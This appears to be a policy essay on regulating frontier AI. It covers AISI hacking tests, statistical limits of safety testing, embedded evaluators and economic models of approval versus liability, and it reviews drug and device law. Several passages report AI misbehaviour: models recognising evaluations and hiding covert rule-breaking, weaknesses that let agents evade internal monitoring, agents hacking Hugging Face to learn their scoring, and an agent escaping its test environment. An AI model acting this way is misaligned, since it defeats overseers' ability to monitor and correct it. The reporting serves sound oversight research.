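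The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A standard Windows protection was also off, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than the researchers had intended. But the models might have done better with a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human partner. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but still called the result a significant step up.

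Despite those reservations, the test gave a clear result for an existing model and distinguished two generations that a customer might have thought similar. This is strong evidence that a regulator can measure hacking ability before release. But the episode is also evidence against relying on forecasts. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, told The Guardian, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If AISI could not predict the next year's models, a regulator would struggle to do what Salvador's plan requires and judge a model before its training begins.

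Knowing what a model can do still isn't enough for a regulator to judge how dangerous its release would be. AISI tested the model with its safeguards off, so it found out what someone could do with stolen weights or after defeating the safeguards. Ordinary customers get a model that should refuse to attack a network, and the test didn't measure how reliably it refuses.

### Why a clean result proves less

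If a model breaks into a network during a test, it clearly has that ability, but if it fails, the testers may have given it poor tools or too little time. Tests of safeguards have the same problem, because the company wants the testers' attacks to fail.

If testers hold 10,000 conversations with a model and it never gives dangerous help, a standard statistical rule puts the true failure rate below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. At 100 million customer conversations a day, that could still mean up to 30,000 failures daily. If the model fails once in a million conversations, the testers had only about a 1% chance of seeing a failure, while the public would see about 100 on the first day. This is the best argument for Ball's view that developers need data from large-scale use. However, the calculation assumes that customers behave like testers, and criminals deliberately search for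 conversations that get dangerous help.

OpenAI gave CAISI, the US evaluation centre, early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that browses the web and acts for its user, and this helped the evaluators understand how the system worked. They later attacked the released version and found two security flaws that OpenAI had missed. Combined with a method of hijacking the agent, the flaws let an attacker take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI disclosed this in September 2025 and said it had fixed the flaws within one business day. The case lends support to prior approval, because a longer review might have caught the flaws before launch, and to permissionless innovation, because OpenAI ran the system itself and could repair them almost at once.

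### When a model suspects a test

Tests of what a model will choose to do are also less reliable because the model may recognise them. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. An AI model might do something similar without being programmed to.

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better than chance, though not as well as people. Also in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, trained two models not to break rules covertly. One of them, o3, covertly broke rules in 13% of test cases before the training and 0.4% after it. But the trained models also reasoned more often that they were in a test, and when the researchers removed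 that reasoning, covert rule-breaking went up. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from models noticing that they were being tested.

These models are old by the standards of late 2026, but there is no evidence that newer ones are worse at recognising tests. This makes a developer's favourable test results hard to interpret. For example, OpenAI says its own evaluations found GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Those scores could reflect a real improvement, but a model that had learned to recognise tests might get them too.

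Tests of ability are less affected by a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Astra's break-in at Zero Energy showed that it could break into such a network, whether or not it guessed that the network was fake. A model could still hide an ability by failing on purpose, which is another reason to trust successes more than failures. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July pose a different problem, since METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored.

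A regulator that relied on staged tests of behaviour could therefore approve a model that acts differently once customers have it. Evaluators can reduce the problem by studying how the model behaves during ordinary work, much of which happens inside the company.

### Evaluators inside the company

Developers know their models better than any outsider, so some evaluators now work on the developers' premises. In March, METR (2026) reported that David Rein, a member of its staff, had spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. He found several new weaknesses, none of which severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published report on the risk of sabotage by its model. METR also tested models that companies shared with it and studied information they don't publish. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*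 (2026), METR judged that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission. An outsider with access only to the public product could hardly have reached this judgement.

Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, report a similar exercise at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Kaufman came from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. The two read OpenAI's code and internal documents and interviewed about a dozen of its engineers and researchers. They mainly examined how much of the agents' activity the system monitored and whether an agent could switch the monitoring off or get around it. They found several ways to weaken it, one of which could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions.

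OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had agreed not to reveal independently what it removed. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs. They had examined the system only as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding it then, and it had changed by the time the summary appeared on 22 October.

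Two agreements that autumn made such access more regular. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish. In November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

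These agreements weaken the objection that outsiders always know less than the company. Resident evaluators can see how agents behave in ordinary use, which a model is less likely to treat as a test. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom American regulators place inside large banks. But the law puts those examiners there and a bank can't choose or remove them, whereas an AI company can choose its evaluators, negotiate what they examine, and decline to renew the agreement. Companies also worry that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals, so they have a commercial reason to keep the scope narrow. Congress could make access compulsory and let an agency choose the evaluators without requiring models to be approved before release.

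### Can the government hire enough experts?

Ball complained that nobody he knew in the administration had frontier AI experience. The harder question for supporters of approval is whether this shortage is permanent. Congress can pay to end a temporary shortage, but a permanent one means an approval agency will always make poorly informed decisions.

Much of the American shortage looks temporary, because officials caused part of it by dismissing CAISI's new head and reportedly halting its work. Britain did the opposite, and AISI now runs some of the most informative tests in the world. AISI had help with Zero Energy from SpecterOps, an American security company, and from the National Cyber Security Centre, so a government can get expert testing without employing every expert itself.

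Other parts of the problem will last. Ball thinks a safety standard written in June could be irrelevant by September, so an agency would have to keep revising its rules even if its staff were excellent. Hayek's worry about choosing the experts also applies, because a minister who doesn't understand AI has to decide whose advice to trust. Many of the best candidates will have worked for the companies they would regulate, as CAISI's dismissed head had. Hiring them would make regulatory capture more likely, but without them the agency would lack expertise.

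Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, propose a way for a government to start regulating AI before it has enough experts. They think regulators are better at judging whether a company's safety practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules for them. Lawmakers would first set broad principles, such as that frontier systems must be safe and secure, and companies would work out how to comply under close supervision from regulators and outside experts. The rules would become more specific as the government built up expertise. They consider building that expertise urgent.

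This makes good use of developers' knowledge, but it would not answer Ball's complaint that developers couldn't find out what was required of them. Schuett and colleagues accept that principles give companies less certainty than rules do, and they assume that frontier developers can cope. That assumption is more plausible when a regulator can only criticise a company's methods than when it can block the product. Under an approval law, a vague principle enforced by an inexperienced agency could delay a safe model for months.

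Even a well-staffed agency would see each model later than its developer does, and for less time. Lawmakers would therefore still have to require developers to produce evidence, whether through approval, disclosure duties or audits, and punish them for hiding bad results.

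## The cost of mistakes in each direction

A regulator with imperfect tests will sometimes approve something harmful (a false approval) and sometimes block or delay something safe (a false rejection). If companies release every model without review, no safe model is blocked or delayed, but every harmful one reaches the public. An agency that refuses every model keeps the harmful ones from the public but also blocks all the safe ones. Any policy in between allows some of each error, so choosing one requires estimating how often each error happens and how much harm it does.

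### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a harmless model is worth 100 to society, a harmful one is worth nothing, and two in every 100 models are harmful. A harmful model that reaches the public does damage H, which counts only the harm that nobody can correct afterwards.

If companies release first, society gains 100 per model in 98% of cases and loses H in the other 2%, for an average of 98 − 0.02H per model.

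Now suppose an agency reviews every model before release. The delay takes 10 off the value of each harmless model. The review catches 60% of the harmful models and wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless ones. Approved harmless models make up 93.1% of the models reviewed and are worth 90 each, which contributes 83.79 to the average. Harmful models that pass review make up 0.8%. The average result per model reviewed is 83.79 − 0.008H.

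Review therefore costs 14.21 per model and prevents damage of 0.012H. It is the better policy once H exceeds about 1,184, or nearly 12 times the value of a harmless model. Changing one assumption at a time moves that threshold a long way:

| Change to the example | Review is better once H exceeds about |
|---|---|
| None | 1,184 |
| Review catches only 20% of harmful models | 3,550 |
| Delay costs 2 instead of 10 | 564 |
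| Only 2 models in 1,000 are harmful | 12,059 |

A weak test triples the threshold, because the agency imposes the same delay but prevents much less harm. A quick review halves the threshold. In the original example, delay accounts for about two-thirds of the cost of review and wrongful refusals for the rest. Supporters of approval therefore have as much reason to want a fast agency as an accurate one.

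The harm from releasing a dangerous model depends on the kind of release. If the company runs the model itself, the harm is limited to the damage done before somebody notices. If it publishes the weights, the harm includes any damage people do with them from then on. The same review could easily be worth doing for published weights but not for a model the company runs itself.

H is very large for a catastrophe. At the $13 million per death that American transport officials use, a pandemic that killed a million people would cost $13 trillion. If a harmless model is worth $100 billion, H is 13,000, which is above every threshold in the table. But if only one model in 10,000 would cause such a pandemic, the threshold rises to about 240,000 and releasing first is clearly the better policy. The answer depends mostly on a probability that nobody knows, so people who agree about the size of the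 danger can still disagree about approval.

The example also assumes that review does not change how companies behave. If companies test more carefully because they need approval, as Carpenter and Ezell expect, fewer harmful models will reach the agency. Review would then be worth more than it is in the example.

### When to stop, proceed or watch

Since 2013, industry groups in Europe have promoted an "innovation principle" as a counterweight to the precautionary principle. Under the innovation principle, governments would assess how each new rule would affect innovation. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (2025), Kim Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, argues that a regulator can follow both principles in their weak forms. Kaivanto argues that only the strong forms conflict, because each treats one kind of error as so terrible that no benefit could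 make up for it. The weak forms treat both errors as finite losses, which a regulator can weigh against each other.

He sets out the weighing with signal detection theory, a method for making decisions from unreliable evidence. Imagine that tests give each product a score. Harmful products tend to score higher than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. The regulator picks a cut-off and stops everything above it. Expected costs are lowest when a score at the cut-off is this many times as likely to come from a harmful product as from a harmless one:

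(share harmless ÷ share harmful) × (cost of a false rejection ÷ cost of a false approval)

In the worked example, there are 49 harmless models for every harmful one, and blocking a harmless model causes a loss of 100. If H, the loss from allowing a harmful model, is 1,000, the regulator should stop a model only if its test result is at least 4.9 times (49 × 100 ÷ 1,000) as likely for a harmful model as for a harmless one. If H is a million, this threshold falls to 0.0049, so the regulator should stop every model unless its test result is more than about 200 times as likely for a harmless model as for a harmful one.

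Kaivanto derives three responses from this:

- **Stop** when a false approval would cost so much, and the tests are so weak, that practically no result could justify going ahead. Waiting for better science is then no reason to delay protection, which is the weak precautionary principle.
- **Proceed** when a false rejection would cost so much that practically no result could justify stopping. This is the weak innovation principle.
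- **Watch** in the wide range between them, where test results can still change the decision. The regulator monitors the product and keeps collecting evidence.

"Practically" needs a number, so the regulator also has to decide how small a chance of a surprising result it will ignore.

The quality of the tests matters as much as the costs. Kaivanto measures it by the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless products, in standard deviations. Suppose H is a million and the scores in each group follow a bell curve. With a gap of one standard deviation, fewer than one harmless model in a million would pass, so the regulator might as well ban every model without testing. With a gap of three, about 39% of harmless models would pass, and about one harmful model in 2,000. Better tests would therefore let a cautious regulator approve models it would otherwise have to refuse. People who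 think the tests are worthless will want to stop everything or allow everything, depending on which error they fear slightly more. Kaivanto expects polarisation when the public loses trust in the science.

He also insists that nobody can judge whether precaution is justified without naming the precaution. Wrongly requiring a warning label does little harm, while wrongly imposing a ban may do a great deal, so the same evidence can justify the label but not the ban. The calculation also includes any new danger the precaution creates. This is a good answer to Sunstein's complaint that the precautionary principle forbids every option, though it works only for the weak form of the principle.

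The calculation is much harder for frontier AI, as Kaivanto acknowledges. A general-purpose model has an open-ended range of uses, good and bad, so a regulator can't list all the costs, and interest groups will dispute the figures. A rule about one named danger, such as expert help with a biological weapon, is easier to assess because the regulator has fewer costs to estimate. The weak principles also leave open who has to produce the evidence. They are compatible with each other, but they don't settle which default Congress should adopt.

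### How fast a risky technology should spread

Kaivanto's regulator makes a single decision, but people usually learn about a technology's dangers over many years. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) analyse how quickly a technology should spread while people are still learning about its dangers.

The two economists model an economy with many sectors, each of which can use an old technology or a new one. The new one improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster comes, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes people slightly more confident that none is coming.

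A sector should adopt the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss is the product of the chance that a disaster is coming, the rate at which it would arrive, the chance that the sector would be stuck with the technology, and the loss if it were stuck. The sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should therefore adopt first. Adoption starts slowly and speeds up as confidence grows.

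Acemoglu and Lensman give an example with an initial 20% chance of disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology then cannot stop using it. Twenty years without a disaster would lower the estimated chance to about 8%. In this example, adoption across all sectors should be spread over about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and over almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster.

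A better technology should spread more slowly in sectors where the damage would exceed what the technology produces. More capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and when growth is fast, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay loses little of them. Where the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

The 40 years comes partly from the illustration's assumption that the new technology is no better than the old one at first, so nobody has a reason to hurry. If it already produced 50% more than the old one, the same formula would have about 12% of sectors adopt it at once and all of them within about 30 years. That is still slow, but anyone who quotes the 40 years as a forecast for AI should mention the assumption. The two economists say there is huge uncertainty about the figures.

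They also find that private companies would adopt too fast, because a company bears only part of the damage it causes. One remedy is a tax that is higher in more dangerous sectors. Another is to bar the technology from those sectors until it has proved relatively safe, while allowing it elsewhere. The second approach is closer to the EU's stricter rules for high-risk uses than to requiring an agency to approve each model. An American version might let schools and shops use a new model immediately but keep it out of power grids.

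### Learning by using

Joshua Gans, an economist in Toronto, disputes Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that evidence of danger arrives with time, whether or not anybody uses the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which people discover harm only by using the technology. The more people use it, the more likely they are to discover the harm.

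Suppose a technology brings benefits of 100 a year and has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 400 a year. Using it for one year has an expected loss of 20. But a year of full use reveals whether it is harmful. If it is, people stop using it, and if it isn't, they gain another 100 the following year. The 70% chance of that gain is worth 70, which is more than the expected loss, so the technology is worth trying. If lab research would reveal the same information without anyone using the technology, it would be better to wait.

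The case for speed is weaker when people cannot stop using the technology. An optimistic planner should then hold back somewhat, in case the technology turns out to be harmful. A planner who would otherwise refuse it may still allow a little use, to learn more about it. Gans also points out that good defences reduce the value of rushing, because a government that can limit the damage from an AI attack gains less by finding out early how bad the attack could be.

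Laboratory tests can measure a frontier model's hacking ability but are likely to miss rare failures of its safeguards, so developers learn about some risks before release and others after it. Gans's argument supports releasing a model that runs on the developer's computers when the feared failures would do only modest harm, since the developer can act on what it learns after release.

This argument doesn't extend easily to disasters, because someone has to suffer the harm that provides the information. If the damage in the example were 600 instead of 400, the first year's expected loss would be 80 and the trial would no longer be worthwhile, at least if only one later year counts. A pandemic would be many orders of magnitude worse, and withdrawing the model afterwards would not stop the virus.

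Gans proposes a middle course in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), preferring small-scale experiments to a pause so that people find the harms while they can still limit the damage. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose a similar procedure in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A regulator first decides whether an algorithm can be released immediately or needs a limited trial, then uses the trial results to release or withdraw it. They prefer this to a tax on risk because a regulator can't see what developers expect to go wrong. This is a selective form of prior approval, since the algorithms sent to trial need official consent before a full release.

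### When lawsuits are enough

Anyone who favours releasing AI without prior approval also has to show that the law would hold companies liable for the damage. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published 1984), the Harvard Law School economist Steven Shavell works out when this is likely by comparing lawsuits with safety rules on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to administer.

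For frontier AI, differences in knowledge are mostly a reason to rely on lawsuits rather than regulation. Developers understand their models better than officials do, so they are better placed to choose sensible precautions if they expect to pay for accidents. Security agencies may know more about the people planning attacks, though. Shavell explains in an encyclopedia entry, *Liability for accidents* (2008), that lawsuits work well when victims can easily see how they were harmed, while regulation may have the advantage when finding out takes official effort. For example, a hospital that knows somebody broke into its network may never learn which AI model helped them.

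Injurers are more likely to be able to pay for small harms than for very large ones, which favours lawsuits for the former and rules for the latter. A leading laboratory could compensate a firm whose systems its agents broke into, but not the victims of a pandemic. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and Ball's example of an attack that does more damage than the company is worth is a case of it. Shavell adds that such a company spends too little on prevention and also takes on too much risky work.

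A company also has little to fear from the law if nobody sues, which may happen when harm from AI is spread thinly over many people, appears late or is hard to trace. The standard remedy is to raise the damages. If only one injurer in four ends up in court, the court can charge that one four times the harm, so that the average payment matches the harm. This could work for fraud or privacy violations, but not for a catastrophe whose harm the company couldn't pay for even once.

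Lawsuits often have lower administrative costs than regulation. They are expensive, and Shavell cites estimates of a dollar or more in costs for every dollar that a victim receives. But those costs arise only after harm occurs, whereas a regulator must also examine harmless products. For that reason, *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, a chapter from the US National Academies, recommends lawsuits for very unlikely events. It recommends regulation when companies are too poor to pay for the harm they cause. An AI catastrophe fits both descriptions, so the two recommendations conflict. Since only a handful of companies train frontier models, the paperwork of regulating them would be bearable, and delay would probably matter more.

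Even when victims sue and companies can pay, most accident law makes injurers liable only if they were careless. A developer that takes reasonable care therefore pays nothing for any harm it still causes, and may release more risky models than it would if it bore the whole cost. Strict liability removes this incentive, but it doesn't address harms too large for the developer to pay for.

Shavell concludes that lawsuits suit the typical accident and that direct rules suit activities with significant hazards to health or the environment. His companion article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), adds that neither tool alone gets the level of risk right. Regulators lack information, and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay, so using both is generally better. By these tests, Dickinson is right to leave a defamatory chatbot to the courts, and supporters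 of regulation are right that the threat of a lawsuit is not enough to prevent an engineered epidemic. But Shavell's argument supports safety rules in general, and an enforceable standard or a compulsory audit might satisfy it without giving regulators a veto over each release.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California is now trying to apply existing law to a frontier developer. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, about four months earlier, and other incidents. His office had announced an investigation in September, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026).

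The state relies on two general laws. Its Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it was testing its models. The state also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms a whole community. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

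Dickinson would see this as evidence that old law can reach new technology, and so far it does support him, since the state could act without a new statute. The investigation also brought out information. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told investigators of more than 80 (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). Not all of these were successful attacks, and the allegations remain unproven. If the figures are right, they also illustrate Shavell's worry about suits that never come, because nobody can sue over an incident they haven't heard of.

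California is asking for $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation it proves, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance'* (2026). The total would be $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, or about $88 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face's investigators recorded. Neither sum would worry a company of OpenAI's size for long, though the bad publicity might.

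The state's other requests could matter more. It wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which may be hard to calculate for an internal test that produced no sales. It also wants a court order changing how the company works. With such an order, a judge in a suit about past harm would set rules for the company's future tests. These rules could be quite effective against OpenAI but would not bind its competitors.

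The complaint also alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent escaped its test environment during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. If that is true, the company's first round of corrections had improved detection but did not stop the run promptly. A two-hour delay is tolerable when an agent is talking to a chatbot, but it could be disastrous if the agent were attacking a hospital.

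By 17 November no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law, so the case is good evidence that a state can quickly start correcting mistakes after the fact, but not yet that the correction works. It is also an easy case in one respect, because the attacker and the victim were identified within weeks and the known damage was limited.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026. On 14 October it sent each company a civil subpoena of more than 50 pages, as PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy* reports. The commission asked for documents on the incidents in which agents had entered other organisations' systems, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, and planned to question senior executives under oath.

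The commission is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices. It has also used this power against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested in September that developers should be liable when their agents cause harm by hacking during assigned cybersecurity tests. That standard would be closer to strict liability than to a ban on deception, and the commission would probably need to persuade a court to accept it.

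At the time of the subpoenas, the commission was still gathering evidence and had not accused either company of breaking the law. The federal inquiry can reach further than California's suit because it covers two leading developers and could produce a standard that others follow. But it may take longer, and the models under investigation may be obsolete by the time it ends.

Deception claims could also discourage companies from making promises. A developer that publishes detailed safety commitments is easier to accuse of misleading people than one that says nothing, because regulators can compare its conduct with those commitments. If enforcement relies mainly on deception claims, careful lawyers will advise their clients to promise less. A legal duty to publish a safety plan would reduce that problem, because a company could not escape liability by staying silent.

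## The record of approval systems and open markets

The lawsuits and inquiries against OpenAI and Anthropic are too recent to show how well correction after the fact works for AI. Drugs, medical devices and the internet have longer records, and China has required official checks on public AI services since 2023. Supporters of prior approval usually cite thalidomide and defenders of permissionless innovation usually cite the internet, but both examples are more complicated than either side tends to admit.

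### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

American drug approval began after a mass poisoning. In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. *Certified Safe* recounts that the liquid contained a toxic chemical used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. Congress responded with a 1938 law that required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. If the FDA didn't object within 60 days, the company could go ahead. The missed-deadline clause in the American AI Security Act would work in much the same way.

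Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in Europe in the late 1950s, caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, held up the American application because she thought the company hadn't tested the drug adequately.

The law protected Americans less well than this story suggests. It exempted drugs that companies gave to doctors for research, and almost nobody supervised that research. The political scientist David Seidman wrote in his 1977 article *The Politics of Policy Analysis* that 1,200 American doctors received more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets. About 20,000 patients took the drug, and doctors reported that 624 of them were pregnant. Seidman counts ten American babies with deformities, while *Certified Safe* reports 17.

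Critics doubt that drug approval deserves the credit for keeping thalidomide off the US market. In a 2024 Cato Institute article, they point out that the FDA was still reviewing the drug, and had not rejected it, when news of the birth defects arrived. They see no reason to think the agency would have rejected it in the end. They also quote two drug researchers who believed that even the stricter law of 1962 would not have kept it off the market.

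They may be right, but in this case delay alone was enough. While Kelsey was asking for more evidence, doctors abroad worked out what the drug did. The American review succeeded partly because other countries had already put thalidomide on sale. The case is therefore also an example of learning about a danger through use, which did terrible harm.

The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA had decided that it was safe and effective. Applications were no longer approved by default if the agency did not respond. The amendments also gave the FDA control over tests on people. Applications grew longer. According to Seidman, the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 430 pages for a new drug in 1958, 12,370 for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968. Douglas Throckmorton, a senior drug official quoted in an FDA account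 of the amendments, called the resulting process "the gold standard to which other countries aspire".

### Peltzman on what the law cost

The economist Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) made the best-known case that the 1962 law did more harm than good. He counted new chemical entities, meaning drugs with a single formula that nobody had sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970, a fall of 61%.

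The number of new drugs might have fallen even without the law, so Peltzman built a model to estimate how many would have been introduced without it. He assumed that companies develop more drugs when they expect a larger market and fewer when many formulas are already available. He fitted the model to the years up to 1962. For the years afterwards, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year, roughly 25 more than companies introduced. He attributed the whole difference to the law.

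Peltzman then asked whether the missing drugs would have been effective. If advertising had been tricking doctors into prescribing useless drugs before 1962, demand for a new drug should have dropped as doctors learned that it didn't work. He compared demand shortly after launch with demand four years later and found little difference, so he concluded that the law had little waste to prevent. As Seidman summarises the results, consumers gained about $100 million a year from avoiding ineffective drugs, but lost $300–400 million from having fewer drugs and less information, and about $50 million more from weaker competition. Peltzman compared the net loss to a tax of 5–10% on drug purchases.

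The estimate of the fall in new drugs is stronger than the estimate of its cost. The model uses only 15 yearly observations, and the thalidomide scare could have made companies and doctors more cautious under any law. But Britain had the same scare, and the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and only about half as many in 1966–71, so something specific to the United States was probably holding drugs back.

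The cost estimate assumes that doctors can tell within four years whether a drug works. Seidman doubted this, because doctors learn little from experience without large controlled experiments. A useless drug appears to work when patients would have recovered anyway, so it could keep selling for decades. Steady demand can therefore coexist with a great deal of waste. *The Political Demand for FDA's New Drug Approval Process*, a reply to Peltzman, adds that without an official referee, cheap and poor trials drive out expensive and good ones. An unregulated market would then have more drugs and worse evidence about them.

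The FDA defended the law at Senate hearings in 1973, arguing that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same for 22 years, so the law had mainly kept out minor ones. Peltzman answered that the agency's idea of importance was subjective, and that an unpublished version of its list showed a significant change.

Peltzman's article leaves out the law's effects on safety, which he covered in a longer study. Seidman calls that analysis highly speculative, since nobody knows how many disasters the law prevented. Peltzman cautiously concluded that the law had so far neither brought significant safety benefits nor blocked an extraordinary medical advance. He still thought Americans would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide disaster in return for faster progress.

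William Wardell, a pharmacologist, compared the drugs on sale in Britain and the United States instead of relying on market demand as Peltzman had. He found that the United States lagged well behind and judged that it had lost more than it gained from its caution. But some of the lag came from the way the FDA worked, which the agency could fix without a new law. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and staff told Seidman that a single suspicious official had been able to block them. After the agency removed some of the bottlenecks, Wardell told the Senate in 1974 that it had "improved markedly".

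At the 1973 hearings, Peltzman mentioned practolol, a British heart drug that Americans couldn't get. Its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s because it had seriously damaged some patients' eyes. American patients benefited from that delay, though a single drug can't settle the argument.

### The right threshold depends on the disease

Drug trials can mislead, so the FDA has to decide how much risk of error to accept. Its usual standard allows a 2.5% chance that a drug with no effect will pass. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated what the figure would be if the agency minimised the total harm from false approvals and false rejections, as Kaivanto's regulator does. They used American public health data to estimate the severity of each disease.

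For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, the best threshold was between 23.9% and 27.8%. The usual standard would let through about 25 of every 1,000 useless drugs in final trials, and this one roughly 240 to 280. The best threshold is higher because dying patients lose far more by missing a drug that works than by trying one that fails. For prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly, the best threshold was 1.2–1.5%, so the FDA's standard is too lenient for that disease. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), an earlier version, gave 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

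These figures depend on assumptions, including the probability, before the trial, that a drug works. Montazerhodjat and Lo also assume that every useless drug has side effects, which makes wrongful approvals look worse. But their calculation holds the supply of drugs fixed, which makes a looser standard look better. If the FDA accepted a 28% error rate, companies would have more reason to submit drugs they privately expected to fail, and more useless drugs would get through.

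The general result is still persuasive. An agency can be too strict and too lenient at the same time if it applies one standard to products with very different stakes.

### Medical devices under lighter review

Until 1976 the FDA could act against a dangerous medical device only after it was on sale, by seizing it or going to court. According to *Reassessing the Regulation of High Risk Medical Device Cases* (2019), a committee attributed 10,000 injuries and 751 deaths over a decade to medical devices and recommended a new regulatory system. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women, came to symbolize the problem. The committee's figures are worrying but hard to interpret without knowing how many people used the devices safely.

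In 1976, Congress gave the FDA power to regulate medical devices before sale and sorted them into three classes. Low-risk devices generally need only be made in a registered factory. Moderate-risk devices usually have to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale. High-risk devices generally need full approval based on clinical evidence. In a survey of mostly young firms, FDA-related costs averaged $24 million for a moderate-risk device and $75 million for a high-risk one.

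The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a less strictly regulated class, which lets researchers compare it with similar types that did not move. In *Regulating the Innovators* (2025), the economist Parker Rogers examined moves between 1980 and 2015. Soft contact lenses, for example, went from strict to moderate review, and ventilator tubing from moderate to light. For each group of devices that moved, he measured the change in patents, new firms, prices and injuries, then subtracted the change over the same years in devices that had not moved. He used three comparison sets: types with similar earlier records, types that treat similar conditions, and types that the FDA moved later.

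| Outcome | Strict to moderate review | Moderate to light review |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 140–337% more patents and device submissions | 62% more patents, though not clearly so against the best-matched devices |
| Firms new to the field | Up 600%, from a base of one every ten years | Up 72% |
| Prices of related procedures | No clear change | Down 32% |
| Serious injuries | No consistent change, but a possible rise in hospital stays | Hospital stays down 61–71% |

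The moves to moderate review helped inexperienced firms most. Those with the least experience of FDA delays increased device submissions by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced. This supports the complaint that approval protects established companies. The 32% fall in prices is less certain, because Rogers could link only 15 of the device types to medical procedures and used an AI model to do it. When he used links made by professional medical coders, the fall was about 13%.

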